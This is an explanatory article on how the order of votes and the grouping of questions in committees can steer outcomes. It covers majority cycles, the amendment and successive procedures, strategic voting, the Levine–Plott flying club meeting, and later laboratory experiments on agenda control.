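# Voting order, killer amendments and agenda manipulation in committees

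## How voting in rounds works and when the order matters

Agenda manipulation means steering a group's decision by choosing the order of its votes, without changing anyone's opinion. It becomes possible when a committee, club or parliament has more than two options and decides by a series of majority votes. With two options there is little room for it, because each member backs one and the larger side wins. With three, somebody has to decide which options to put to a vote first, and that decision can change the result. The problem arises wherever one party, such as a minister, a secretary or a language model, drafts a text and others may amend it. The right to amend can limit the drafter's power, but whoever sets the order of votes on the amendments may gain the power the drafter loses.

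The agenda is the ordered list of votes the group will take, including how each vote groups the options. The agenda setter is whoever decides the agenda, such as a chair, a convener or a piece of software. The status quo is what holds if the group adopts nothing. It is almost always one of the options, even though nobody has to propose it.

Curello and Sinander's *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020) traces the literature to books by Duncan Black (1958) and Robin Farquharson (1969). Black, an economist, had already laid out the basic theory of committee votes in a 1948 article. Farquharson drew each voting procedure as a tree that branches at every vote and pioneered the analysis of members who look ahead.

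### One-to-one votes and the majority cycle

Option X beats option Y if more members prefer X to Y, regardless of the other options. An option that beats every other option one-to-one is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher who proposed comparing options in pairs. A group can have at most one, since two would have to beat each other. The Condorcet winner is often a compromise, and Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that with four or more options it may be nobody's first choice.

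Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank three options like this:

- Voter 1: X, then Y, then Z
- Voter 2: Y, then Z, then X
- Voter 3: Z, then X, then Y

Voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. So X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each time by two votes to one. This pattern is called a majority cycle. Each voter has a consistent ranking from best to worst, but the group's preferences form a cycle because a different pair of voters makes up each majority. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it.

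### The amendment procedure

Under the amendment procedure, a group votes on two options at a time, and the winner of each vote is paired with the next option. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the US Congress among its users. In a parliament, one member moves a bill, another moves an amendment, and the chamber votes on the amendment first. This yes-or-no vote is in effect a choice between the amended bill and the original. In the final vote, the chamber chooses between the winning version and the status quo.

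With X and Y in the first vote and Z entering last, the tree has two levels:

```
Vote 1: X or Y?
├─ X survives → Vote 2: X or Z?
│               ├─ X
│               └─ Z
└─ Y survives → Vote 2: Y or Z?
                ├─ Y
                └─ Z
```

A sincere voter votes at each step for the side they prefer, without looking ahead to later votes. If the three voters above vote sincerely, each of the three possible orders gives a different result.

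| Order of entry | First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, then Z | X beats Y (voters 1 and 3) | Z beats X (voters 2 and 3) | Z |
| Y and Z, then X | Y beats Z (voters 1 and 2) | X beats Y (voters 1 and 3) | X |
| Z and X, then Y | Z beats X (voters 2 and 3) | Y beats Z (voters 1 and 2) | Y |

In a cycle of three, the option that enters last wins if everyone votes sincerely. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other. The winner of the first vote has already beaten the only option it can beat, so it loses to the newcomer. A setter who knows the three rankings and expects sincere votes can therefore get any result by putting the preferred option last.

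Adding options can make the outcome worse. Suppose there is a fourth option, W, which each voter ranks directly below Z. If the options enter in the order Z, Y, X, W, then Y beats Z, X beats Y, and W beats X because voters 2 and 3 both rank W above X. The group adopts W even though all three members prefer Z, which the group rejected in the first round. Miller, who gives this example, describes the general method, which is to find a chain in which each option beats the next and then introduce the options in reverse order.

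### Reasoning back from the last vote

In the first row of the table, voter 1 helps X beat Y, but the final winner is Z, voter 1's last choice. If voter 1 had voted for Y in the first vote, Y would have won and then beaten Z. Strategic voting means taking into account, at each vote, what later votes will produce. Much of the literature calls this "sophisticated voting".

We can work out what strategic voters do by starting from the last vote. Only two options remain by then, so everyone may as well vote sincerely, and the result of each possible last vote is predictable. The first vote is therefore a choice between two predicted results. In the order with Z last, a first vote for X is in effect a vote for Z, since Z would beat X. Y would beat Z, so the first vote decides between Y and Z. Voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, so Y wins.

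| Order of entry | What the first vote really offers | Winner | Who votes against a sincere preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, then Z | X leads to Z; Y leads to Y | Y (voters 1 and 2) | Voter 1 backs Y over X |
| Y and Z, then X | Y leads to X; Z leads to Z | Z (voters 2 and 3) | Voter 2 backs Z over Y |
| Z and X, then Y | Z leads to Y; X leads to X | X (voters 1 and 3) | Voter 3 backs X over Z |

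When members vote strategically, the option that enters last loses, and the winner is the option that beats it. The setter can still produce any of the three results, but must save the last place for the option that the desired winner beats. To get Y, for example, the setter puts Z last. But suppose the chair shares voter 3's ranking, expects sincere votes and puts Z last so that it wins. If the members vote strategically, the group adopts Y, which this chair likes least.

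Strategic voting gives the group some protection on longer lists. In the four-option example with W last, Y and Z both beat W, and Y beats Z, so strategic voters end up with Y. Miller reports that under the amendment procedure, strategic voters never end up with an option that everyone ranks below some other option on the list.

All of this assumes that members know how the later votes would go. In a small group they may know one another well enough. Otherwise a straw vote, which is non-binding, can show them one another's preferences, so an agenda setter who is counting on sincere votes has a reason to avoid holding one. A flying club's choice of aircraft provided early evidence of how real members behave.

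Parliamentary rules also limit the setter's choice of order, because the status quo normally comes last, in the final vote on whether to adopt the bill at all. If Z is the status quo, only the first row of each table can occur. Sincere voters then keep Z, even though voters 1 and 2 both prefer Y, while strategic voters adopt Y. Miller concludes that when there is no Condorcet winner, a group can change the status quo more easily if its members vote strategically, unless the status quo loses to every alternative anyway.

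### When the order cannot matter

If there is a Condorcet winner, the amendment procedure always selects it. It must enter the voting at some point, and from then on it beats every option it meets. It also wins when members look ahead and reason back from the last vote, because an option can replace the predicted winner only by beating it, and nothing beats the Condorcet winner.

So the order matters only when majority preferences form a cycle, and Black found a common situation in which they cannot. Suppose the options lie on one line, such as possible amounts for a membership fee, and each member has a favourite point and prefers the closer of any two options on the same side of it. Such preferences are called "single-peaked". If the number of members is odd, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, the member with equally many favourite points on either side.

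Suppose five members have favourite fees of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90. If 50 faces a higher fee, the members at 20, 30 and 50 form a majority for 50, because it is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and the rival. If 50 faces a lower fee, the members at 50, 60 and 90 prefer it for the same reason. So 50 wins every pairwise sequence that includes it. With an even number of members, ties can occur and there may be no Condorcet winner, though at least one option is still unbeaten.

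If nobody proposes 50, the winner is whichever listed fee the median voter likes best, and the group may end up well away from 50 even if nobody manipulates the order. When preferences are single-peaked, an agenda setter gains nothing by reordering the options but may gain a good deal by choosing which ones are on the list. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the median voter result does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension, the case that McKelvey's theorem covers.

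### The successive procedure

Many parliaments in continental Europe, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Norway, use the successive procedure. The chair puts options to a yes-or-no vote one at a time, rather than in pairs, and the first to get a majority is adopted. If every proposal fails, the status quo stands.

```
Vote 1: adopt P?
├─ yes → P
└─ no  → Vote 2: adopt Q?
         ├─ yes → Q
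         └─ no  → R (status quo)
```

A sincere vote is harder to define here, because a "no" to P could lead to either Q or R. Farquharson defined it as a vote for the branch that contains the member's most preferred outcome among those still available, so a sincere member votes yes to P only if they prefer P to everything that remains.

A Condorcet winner can fail this test. Bredereck and colleagues give a profile of three voters who rank the options P, Q, R; Q, P, R; and R, P, Q. P beats both Q and R by two to one. If the group votes on P first, however, only the first voter says yes. Q then passes against R, so the group adopts Q although two of its three members prefer P. The median voter's favourite loses here even though the rankings are single-peaked, on a line running Q, P, R with the first voter in the middle. The amendment procedure would have chosen P in any order.

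Bredereck and colleagues observe that under sincere voting, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed to win only from one of the last two places on the list. No earlier option can pass, because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to it. When the Condorcet winner comes up, it needs a majority that ranks it above every option still to come, which is guaranteed only if at most one remains. If more remain, a majority can vote it down even if its members prefer different alternatives.

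Sincere voting can also mean that members vote yes on any proposal they prefer to the status quo. This reverses the advice to the setter. If P comes first, it passes at once, because the first two voters both prefer it to R. If Q comes first, the same two voters adopt Q, and P never comes to a vote. So a late place helps a proposal if members hold out for their favourite, and an early place helps if they accept any improvement. Under either habit, some order defeats P. Miller calls the procedure "quite erratic" for this reason and expects it to encourage strategic voting. Strategic voters adopt P in either order.

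The choice of procedure matters as much as the order. In the three-voter cycle, the amendment and successive procedures give different results even with the same rankings and the same list X, Y, Z. Under the amendment procedure, sincere voters choose Z and strategic voters choose Y. Under the successive procedure, with votes cast on Farquharson's reading, sincere voters choose Y and strategic voters choose X.

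### Voting question by question

Some amendments are compatible, so a group can vote on each one separately. For example, a library board might have a refurbishment plan and two proposed additions to it, longer opening hours and a new reading room. If all three board members prefer any version of the plan to the status quo, the final vote on the plan can be ignored.

```
Vote 1: add longer hours?
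├─ yes → Vote 2: add the reading room?
│        ├─ yes → hours and room
│        └─ no  → hours only
└─ no  → Vote 2: add the reading room?
         ├─ yes → room only
         └─ no  → plain plan
```

Ann ranks the hours alone first, then the plain plan, then the room alone, and both additions together last because of the cost. Boris has the same order with the hours and the room swapped. Carla thinks the additions are worth having only together, so she ranks the pair first, then the plain plan, then the hours alone, then the room alone.

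The plain plan is the Condorcet winner. Boris and Carla prefer it to the hours alone, Ann and Carla prefer it to the room alone, and Ann and Boris prefer it to both. But sincere voting does not select it. On the first question, Ann and Carla vote for longer hours because each one's favourite plan includes them. On the second, Ann and Boris vote against adding the room because they think doing both costs too much. The board therefore adopts the hours alone, which is Ann's favourite. If Boris had been the chair and had put the reading room to a vote first, the same reasoning would have given him the room alone.

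Carla can stop this if she looks ahead. She knows that the room will fail once the hours have passed, so she votes against the hours, and the board ends with the plain plan. The problem arises because each member's view of one addition depends on whether the other passes. Miller shows that when members judge each amendment independently of the others, sincere voting question by question adopts the Condorcet winner if there is one. Additions that compete for the same budget, like the hours and the room, do not meet that condition.

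## The flying club meeting

In the early 1970s, a flying club of about 65 members had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Michael Levine, a law professor, and Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, saw a chance to test whether a person could steer a real group to a particular result by writing its agenda. They described the attempt in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977). According to their companion article, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

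With 300 possible fleets, the amendment procedure would take 299 votes, too many for a club meeting. The club can instead vote on features, such as the number of planes, and after each vote discard every fleet that does not fit the result. The library board in the previous section voted this way on its two additions. Whoever writes the questions decides which fleets are grouped together on each side of a vote, and therefore which members vote together.

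One of the two authors wrote the club's agenda. Both wanted seven planes, including two of a model they called type C. Plott (1986) recalls in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that the theory behind the agenda was untested and the members' preferences were largely unknown.

### The agenda, item by item

The agenda had five items, in this order:

1. The primary type, meaning the model that would make up most of the fleet, chosen by written ballot with members ranking the candidates
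2. The size of the fleet
3. Whether the fleet should be mixed, with some planes of a secondary type
4. The secondary type
5. Equipment

Each item makes sense as a way of bringing together members who would disagree later.

A ranked ballot settles a contest among several models in one round, so nobody can gain or lose from the order in which the models are compared. Because the ballot is written, members also learn less about one another's preferences than they would from a show of hands. A vote on the *primary* type leaves room for a secondary one, so a member who wanted a couple of planes of another model could support the most popular model without giving anything up.

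The club voted next on the size of the fleet, before deciding which models the extra planes would be. Members who wanted more planes of the primary type and members who wanted some of a secondary type could both vote for a large fleet. If the club had already settled on C's as the extra planes, members who disliked C's would have had a reason to keep the fleet small. A large fleet also made a mixture more acceptable to members who mainly cared about the primary type, because a fleet of seven with two secondary planes would still have five of the model they wanted.

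The third item was whether the fleet should be mixed or uniform. Supporters of type C and supporters of its main rival, type A, were on the same side. If members had instead voted on whether to add two C's, A's supporters could have joined those who wanted a uniform fleet and defeated the proposal.

By the fourth item, the members who opposed any mixture had already lost and could only choose between secondary types. Because C was cheaper than A, some of them might have supported C even though they had never wanted it.

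Leaving equipment until last protected the size of the fleet, because a club that had already chosen expensive equipment would have had a reason to buy fewer planes.

### The votes

The club chose seven planes by 14 votes to 6. Thirteen members voted for a mixture with two secondary planes. The vote between C and A was tied 10 to 10. The board later bought C's because they were cheaper, so the club ended up with the fleet that Levine and Plott wanted.

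The agenda influenced the last step less than the earlier ones. Half of the voters wanted A, and one switched vote would have given the club two A's. The authors got the model they preferred because the board was concerned about price. But the vote for two secondary planes was decisive, and a later questionnaire showed that it mattered most to the outcome.

### The fleet that lost

After the meeting, a questionnaire asked the members how they ranked the fleets. According to those rankings, the Condorcet winner was a seven-plane fleet with one A, so a majority preferred it to the fleet the club bought.

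The vote on size cannot have eliminated this fleet, because it also had seven planes. The club eliminated it by voting for two secondary planes, before voting between A and C. Even if A had won the tied vote, the club would have bought two A's rather than one.

An invented example with three members shows how this can happen. Suppose the club has already agreed on seven planes and is deciding whether to have one or two A's and whether to have one or two C's, with the primary type making up the rest.

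- Member 1 likes A's and wants two of them: two A's, one A, two C's, one C
- Member 2 likes C's and wants two of them: two C's, one C, one A, two A's
- Member 3 wants a single A but thinks two A's cost too much: one A, one C, two C's, two A's

One A is the Condorcet winner. Members 2 and 3 prefer it to two A's, and members 1 and 3 prefer it to either one C or two C's. But whether sincere voters choose it depends on which question comes first.

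| Order of questions | First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, then type | Two beats one (members 1 and 2) | C beats A (members 2 and 3) | Two C's |
| Type, then number | A beats C (members 1 and 3) | One beats two (members 2 and 3) | One A |

When the three members vote on the number of planes first, members 1 and 2 form a majority for two planes, but they disagree about which two. When the members vote on the type first, they choose the Condorcet winner.

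The club's own figures point to a similar alliance. Suppose the same twenty people voted on the number of secondary planes as on the other questions, they held the rankings found by the questionnaire, and none was indifferent between the fleets. Then at least 11 of them preferred the fleet with one A to the fleet with two C's. Only seven of the twenty did not vote for two secondary planes, so at least four of the 13 who did preferred the single A to the fleet they helped bring about.

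Strategic voting would have protected those members. In the example, member 1 can foresee that a vote for two planes leads to two C's, while a vote for one leads to one A. Member 1 therefore votes for one plane, although a sincere vote would be for two, and the group adopts the Condorcet winner. This depends on member 1 knowing how the others would vote on the type. In the real club, the supporters of A would have had to anticipate that A and C would tie and that the board would break the tie in favour of C.

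### The chairman's attempts to put other questions

The chairman tried three times during the meeting to put a question that was not on the agenda. He was ruled out of order each time, so none of these questions came to a vote.

The rankings in the questionnaire suggest that much depended on those rulings. If anyone had managed to get a vote between two complete fleets, the fleet with a single A would have beaten any other. Voting on the secondary type before the number of secondary planes could also have let that fleet win, as in the example, although the even split between A and C makes that less certain. A straw vote on complete fleets would have shown the supporters of A that two secondary planes might well mean two C's.

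Presiding over the meeting therefore gave the chairman no control over its result. In this club, the agenda setter was the person who wrote the list of items, and the list had force because the meeting stuck to it. Members could vote as they liked on every item, but they had no way to add one. Most of them preferred another fleet to the one chosen, but the meeting never voted on that fleet as a whole.

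### How much one meeting can prove

In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, an early version of this work, Levine and Plott (1975) claimed that the grouping of options is a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is regular enough for a mathematical model to capture. The club was one case, and its members did not vote a second time on a different agenda, so nobody can observe what they would otherwise have bought. Plott concedes that the question of whether the agenda was responsible for the choice "can never be answered", though he thinks educated guesses are possible.

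The agenda did lead to the fleet its designers wanted, one of a few hundred possible. This would be unlikely by luck if every fleet had an equal chance, but some were likelier than others, since discussions before the meeting had presumably shown which models and sizes had support. The vote for seven planes is weak evidence of steering because the questionnaire also put a seven-plane fleet first. A failed agenda would have been harder to publish, so the success of the one published attempt is weak evidence of how often such attempts work.

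The best evidence is that the club's purchase differed from the questionnaire's Condorcet winner, so the quality of the questionnaire matters. Levine and Plott reconstructed some of the rankings, and a few errors could change the result of a close comparison. Members also answered the questionnaire after the decision, when they knew the outcome and might have changed their minds. If they had grown fonder of the fleet they bought, they would have ranked it too high, which would make the finding stronger. Regret would have biased the rankings the other way.

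Twenty members, fewer than a third of the club, voted on size, and the same number voted on the secondary type. A questionnaire that reached a different set of people could find a different Condorcet winner even if everyone at the meeting got what they wanted. The estimate above that four members voted against their own interest depends on the same people having voted and answered the questionnaire.

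Plott names two assumptions that would justify attributing the result to the agenda. The first is that the club's preferences were close to those he and Levine later gave to paid volunteers in the laboratory, and the second is that the club's members turned their preferences into votes in the same way as the volunteers. He points out that more experiments with other sets of preferences can address doubts about the first assumption. The second is a theory of behaviour, and he leaves readers to judge how far it extends to people who were spending their own club's money and may have known one another for years.

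The evidence as a whole makes it likely that the one-A fleet lost because of the questions on the secondary planes. It gives much less support to the idea that whoever writes the agenda can get any fleet they want. The authors' fleet was the size the majority wanted, won a clear vote on the number of secondary planes, and needed the board's help on their type.

### Conflicting accounts of the club

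The story has changed in retelling. In 2003, the economist Charles Holt published a version in which Levine and Plott were both members of the club, surveyed the other members before the meeting, used the answers to design the agenda, and were asked to resign after their article came out. The Caltech magazine *Engineering & Science* reprinted this version in a book review, together with a reply from Plott. He said that he had never belonged to the club and that Levine, who was a member, had come to him for advice on running a difficult decision. He also said that the survey went out after the meeting and that nobody was asked to resign.

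Plott's account of when the survey took place is more credible than Holt's. Plott wrote in 1986, long before Holt's version appeared, that the questionnaire followed the decision. The timing matters because someone who already had everyone's rankings could have calculated which agenda questions would work, while Levine and Plott had to guess.

The documents conflict with Plott's memory about membership. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, which he wrote with Levine, describes a club "in which we held membership" and says that, as members, they had preferences about its fleet. The accounts also differ on whose wishes the agenda served. The 1977 article says that Levine and Plott wanted the same fleet, whereas Plott later described the agenda as leading to the decision that Levine liked best. Either way, whoever wrote the agenda had a stake in the result or was working for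 someone who did.

### Was it fair to the members?

Plott writes that only one member knew the purpose of the agenda. The others believed that the list of questions was a way of finding out what the club wanted, and they spent the club's money on the result. A researcher who experiments on people without telling them normally has to show that they would not have minded. According to the questionnaire, a majority of the members would have preferred a different fleet, so it is reasonable to think that some of them would have minded a good deal.

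In the reply printed in *Engineering & Science*, Plott recalls that Levine asked him how to find the best decision. Plott told him that there was no such thing as a "best" or "fair" decision, because the outcome depended on how the agenda was designed. He then persuaded Levine to let him design procedures that would be "fair" and would also lead to Levine's preferred result. Plott adds that the club liked the agenda and congratulated Levine on a job well done.

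This argument has some merit. With a few hundred possible fleets and one evening, somebody had to group the options, and any grouping would have favoured some fleets over others, even one written without any thought for its effects. More generally, according to the 1977 article, there is probably no nondictatorial way of combining a group's preferences that reliably meets minimal standards of consistency.

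But the argument is weakest in the case it is supposed to defend. If the questionnaire is right, this club had a Condorcet winner, which had a better claim than the option it adopted. Levine and Plott could not have known that before the meeting, but they could have told the members that the order of the questions might affect the result, who had written the agenda, and with which fleet in mind. The fact that every agenda has some effect is a reason for more disclosure, because members who assume an agenda is neutral have no reason to examine it.

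The congratulations prove little for the same reason. Members who did not know the purpose of the agenda could judge only whether the meeting seemed orderly and open, and it evidently did. Forty years later, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) designed a system of subcommittees that steers a group of ten towards an option chosen by an administrator. They required that members see the process as "fair", even though those members might strongly reject it if they knew its aims and consequences. The volunteers in their experiments did think it fair.

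Plott and Merlob also offer a defence that does not depend on the members' approval. They suggest that a better understanding of manipulation may help groups protect themselves against it. This could not help the flying club's members, who learned of the design, if at all, after the planes had been chosen. But publishing the agenda and its purpose gave anyone who read the article, including members of other clubs, a reason to ask before the first vote what would happen if the questions came in another order.

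## Laboratory committees with a controlled agenda

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give several committees the same preferences and change only the agenda, which was not possible with the flying club. Plott and Levine did this with paid students. The experimenter tells each student how much money they will earn for each option the group might choose. Students have a reason to prefer the options that pay them more, so the experimenter knows every ranking before the meeting starts.

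### Voting without knowing what comes next

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine consider a member who has to choose between two groups of options and does not know how the later votes will go. They assume that the member follows one of three rules:

- Seek the best: vote for the group that contains your favourite among the remaining options.
- Avoid the worst: vote against the group that contains your least favourite.
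- Compare averages: vote for the group whose options are worth more to you on average.

Farquharson defines sincere voting as seeking the best. The other two rules allow for cautious members, or members who would give up some chance of their favourite for a better set of alternatives.

An outsider cannot tell which rule a particular member will follow, so the model gives each rule a fixed probability. The chance that a member votes for a group of options is the sum of the probabilities of the rules that favour it. The agenda setter can use these chances to work out how likely each group is to get a majority, then multiply the results along the path of votes that leads to an option to find the chance that the agenda produces it. The setter can then compare agendas. If each vote splits the remaining options into two groups, three options allow three agendas, four allow 15 and five allow 105.

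Here is one step of the calculation for an invented committee of 21 members, the size Plott and Levine used. The options are J, K, L and M, and the members have these payoffs:

| Members | J | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $8 | $6 | $3 | $1 |
| 7 | $3 | $1 | $8 | $6 |
| 6 | $8 | $1 | $6 | $5 |

J is the Condorcet winner because it beats L and M by 14 to 7 each, and everyone prefers it to K. Suppose the first vote is between the pair J and K and the pair L and M. Whichever rule they follow, the eight members in the top row vote for J and K, and the seven in the second row vote for L and M.

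The six in the bottom row are harder to predict. Their favourite is J, so they will vote for J and K if they seek the best. Their worst option is K, so they will vote for L and M if they avoid the worst. They will also choose L and M if they compare averages, which are $5.50 for L and M and $4.50 for J and K. Suppose that each member has a 40 per cent chance of seeking the best, a 35 per cent chance of avoiding the worst and a 25 per cent chance of comparing averages. Each of the six then has a 40 per cent chance of voting for J and K. J and K have eight of the 11 votes they need, so at least three of the six must vote for them. If the six decide independently, the chance of that is 46 per cent.

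After that, the result is certain, because J would beat K and L would beat M unanimously. This agenda therefore produces J with a probability of 46 per cent and L with a probability of 54 per cent, although two thirds of the committee prefer J to L. If the committee instead chose first between the pair J and L and the pair K and M, all 21 members would vote for J and L under any of the three rules, and J would then be certain to win.

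The forecast depends heavily on how common each rule is. If 60 per cent of members sought the best, the first agenda would produce J 82 per cent of the time. To get L, a setter would need to know quite a lot about how people vote, as well as what they want.

### Four committees with the same payoffs

Plott and Levine ran four experiments, each with 21 paid students and the same five options and payoffs, changing only the agenda. Option 1 was the Condorcet winner, beating option 2 by 11 votes to 10 and options 3 and 4 by 14 to 7.

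When only two options remain, each side of the vote contains a single option, so all three rules lead every member to vote for the option that pays more. Option 1 would therefore beat option 3 by 14 to 7 in a last vote. To get option 3 adopted, an agenda setter has to eliminate option 1 earlier, in a vote that groups it with an option that enough of its supporters dislike. Option 2 is easier to defeat, since a single member who misread the payoffs would be enough to reverse a vote of 11 to 10.

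Three of the four agendas produced the option that Plott and Levine had designed them to produce. If each of the five options had been equally likely every time, the chance of three or more successes in four attempts would have been about 3 per cent. This baseline is rough because some options had much more support than others. Still, Plott and Levine had set the payoffs themselves, so they did not have to rely on a questionnaire to learn members' preferences, as they had at the club.

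### The straw vote

The committee did not choose the option that the fourth agenda was meant to produce. During that meeting, the members held a straw vote, which revealed their preferences to one another.

The invented committee shows why a straw vote can have this effect. The six members in the bottom row may vote against J and K because they fear ending up with K. If a straw vote on favourites shows 14 members for J and seven for L, they learn that K has no chance against J. They then have no reason for caution, so they vote for J and K, and J wins. Two of the model's three rules make sense only for people who do not know what will happen next.

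Plott and Levine blame the straw vote for the failure. In their view, the model describes members who know little about one another's preferences, and that was no longer true of this committee after the straw vote.

A less favourable reading is that the model failed as soon as the committee behaved like an ordinary one. Colleagues often know what the others want, and any of them can ask for a show of hands. If such a request can end an agenda setter's influence, the setter has less power than three successes out of four suggest. The straw vote explanation also came after the result, and one meeting cannot confirm it. The fourth agenda might have failed anyway, and testing this would have required another committee to vote on the same agenda without a straw vote.

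A follow-up experiment found stronger evidence of the setter's influence. In *Communication and Agenda Influence*, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) acknowledge that the earlier experiments severely restricted conversation, and that several theories predicted the agenda would matter less as members talked more. They therefore designed an experiment that encouraged discussion, and the agenda was still "a predominant factor" in what the groups chose. However, members can discuss the merits of the options for an hour without finding out that 14 of them have the same favourite, and they need that count to work out how the later votes will go. The results of the two experiments are therefore compatible, and a member who suspects the agenda is being manipulated would do better to ask for a straw vote than for more debate.

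### Learning to look ahead

A group that meets regularly can also learn where an agenda leads by going through it. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, studied committees that voted on a fixed series of two-way choices. Members at first voted without looking ahead, but more of them voted strategically as they gained experience.

Eckel and Holt also found that holding a series of meetings with unchanged preferences was more likely to lead to strategic voting than making public how many members held each set of preferences. The public information was much like the result of a perfectly honest straw vote.

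This is probably because knowing the numbers helps only members who reason back from the last vote. Someone who has already been through the meeting doesn't need to, because they remember voting for X and getting Z. This makes the fourth Plott and Levine committee look unusual, since a straw vote apparently changed its result in a single meeting. Perhaps members who ask for a straw vote are already thinking ahead.

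Strategic voters can overturn a result even if they are a minority. Suppose seven members rank the options X, Y, Z, another seven rank them Y, Z, X, and the last seven Z, X, Y. A chair who wants Z puts it last, and sincere voters adopt it, as in the three-voter cycle. If three of the members who rank X first switch to Y in the first vote, between X and Y, X still wins by 11 to 10 and the committee still adopts Z. If a fourth switches, Y wins by 11 to 10 and then beats Z.

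Four strategic voters out of 21 are therefore enough. If each of the seven has a 30 per cent chance of looking ahead, the chair gets Z about seven times in eight. If experience raises that chance to 70 per cent, the chair gets Z about one time in eight and otherwise gets Y. According to Eckel and Holt, the setter's control depends on knowing whether members vote strategically. This is hardest to know while members are still learning.

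Committee members learn more slowly from experience outside the laboratory, because a committee rarely votes twice on the same options with the same preferences. Members of a standing committee may learn to distrust a certain kind of question, but they still have to recognise it when it comes up on a different subject.

### A chair who orders separate proposals

In all these experiments, the group chose a single option. Committees also vote on lists of unrelated proposals, any number of which can pass, such as a road in one district and a bridge in another. In standard theory, a chair who controls only the order of such a list has no power if members care only about their own payoffs and cannot make binding deals. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) tested whether that holds when members return favours.

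Their committees had three members and three proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and cost each of the other two members two points. A proposal that passed therefore added two points to the group's total, but two of the three members lost by it. The members knew all the payoffs. With the members and their proposals labelled A, B and C, some possible outcomes are:

| Proposals that pass | Member A | Member B | Member C |
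|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's | +6 | −2 | −2 |
| A's and B's | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| All three | +2 | +2 | +2 |

These four outcomes form a majority cycle. All three members prefer passing all three proposals to passing none. A and B would rather pass only their own two proposals than all three. A and C would rather pass A's alone than A's and B's together. B and C would rather pass none than A's alone.

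Selfish members who look ahead reject every proposal, whatever the order, and end up with nothing. In the third vote, two members would lose points if the proposal passed, and no later vote remains in which anyone could repay them, so they vote no. Everyone can foresee this, so a favour in the second vote earns nothing in return, and neither does one in the first.

Members who return favours behave differently. B may vote for A's proposal in the hope that A will then vote for B's. This favours proposals that come early. The member whose proposal comes last has a reason to support both earlier proposals, while the member whose proposal came first already has the six points by the time the others expect something in return. Fischbacher and Schudy show that if members reciprocate and treat one another alike, a proposal is never more likely to pass in a later position than in an earlier one.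 Under these conditions, a chair cannot improve on putting their own proposal first.

The experimenters ran nine sessions with 225 students at the University of Konstanz in 2008 and 2009. In some sessions the computer chose the voting order at random, and in others one member of each committee served as chair and chose it. The ballot was either open, so members saw who had voted for what, or secret, so they saw only the result.

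| Who chose the order | Ballot | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Secret | 54 |
| Chair | Secret | 48 |
| Computer | Open | 51 |
| Chair | Open | 72 |

Each student voted in 12 rounds, with new partners each time. The students could not communicate or build a reputation, so they could return only favours they had received in the previous minute or two. They earned about 12.50 euros on average.

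Most chairs chose an order that suited themselves, and they benefited from it, especially when the ballot was open. Members whose proposals were helped by the order voted for the chair's proposal more often. Members whose proposals were hurt by it voted for the chair's proposal less often, mostly when the ballot was secret, but not enough to deter the chairs. An open ballot protected chairs because they could see who had refused support, which gave the other members a reason to stay on good terms with them.

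The chairs did not take everything they could, and they returned favours more often than ordinary members did. Committees passed more proposals with a self-interested chair than with a random order, and since each proposal that passed added two points to the total, they also earned more as a whole. Fischbacher and Schudy suggest that having a chair may make members more aware that they can trade votes, and that chairs may feel responsible for repaying those who supported them.

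These results may not extend to committees with a customary order of business, where a chair who changes the order might meet more resistance. The experimenters set no default order, so every chair had to choose one, and members had little reason to resent the choice itself. The sample is also smaller than it looks. The experimenters shuffled students only within separate groups of at least nine, and students in the same group affect one another, so the statistics rest on 13 independent groups, three or four for each version of the experiment.

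### An administrator who divides the committee

Even a chair who controls the whole agenda usually has to put every question to the same people. Plott and Merlob remove that limit in a subcommittee design they call "committee karate". The group must choose one of 15 options. An administrator has partial knowledge of the members' preferences, such as interviews and private conversations might reveal, but cannot add or remove options, pay anybody or overrule a vote.

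The administrator can set up two subcommittees and decide who sits on each, who chairs it, which options it considers, and which option it recommends if its members fail to agree on another. Each subcommittee chooses one option under a simplified version of Robert's Rules of Order, a standard American manual for running meetings. The whole group then votes on the two recommendations.

A small invented case shows how much this adds. Six members of a group of ten rank four options Y, Z, X, W, and the other four rank them Z, X, Y, W. Y is the Condorcet winner and beats Z by six votes to four. The administrator wants Z, and proceeds as follows:

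1. One subcommittee considers X and Y. The administrator gives it three of the members who rank Z first and two of those who rank Y first. It recommends X by three votes to two.
2. The other subcommittee considers Z and W, with the remaining five members. It recommends Z unanimously.
3. The whole group votes on X and Z, and all ten members vote for Z.

If the whole group had voted on the options in pairs, Y would have won in any order. It loses here because it came to a vote only in a room where its supporters were outnumbered three to two, so looking ahead would not have helped them. The unanimous final vote makes the result look far more popular than it is.

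Plott and Merlob tested two versions of the design. One relies on majority voting within the subcommittees, as in the example. The other uses a veto player, a member whose consent every majority needs in order to act. If a subcommittee would recommend the administrator's favourite by default, and the veto player likes that option best, the other members cannot replace it. The experimenters kept the options and the set of rankings fixed, changed which participant held which ranking, and named a new target option from trial to trial. For each target, they used theory to work out which subcommittees should produce it, and the groups tended to choose the target.

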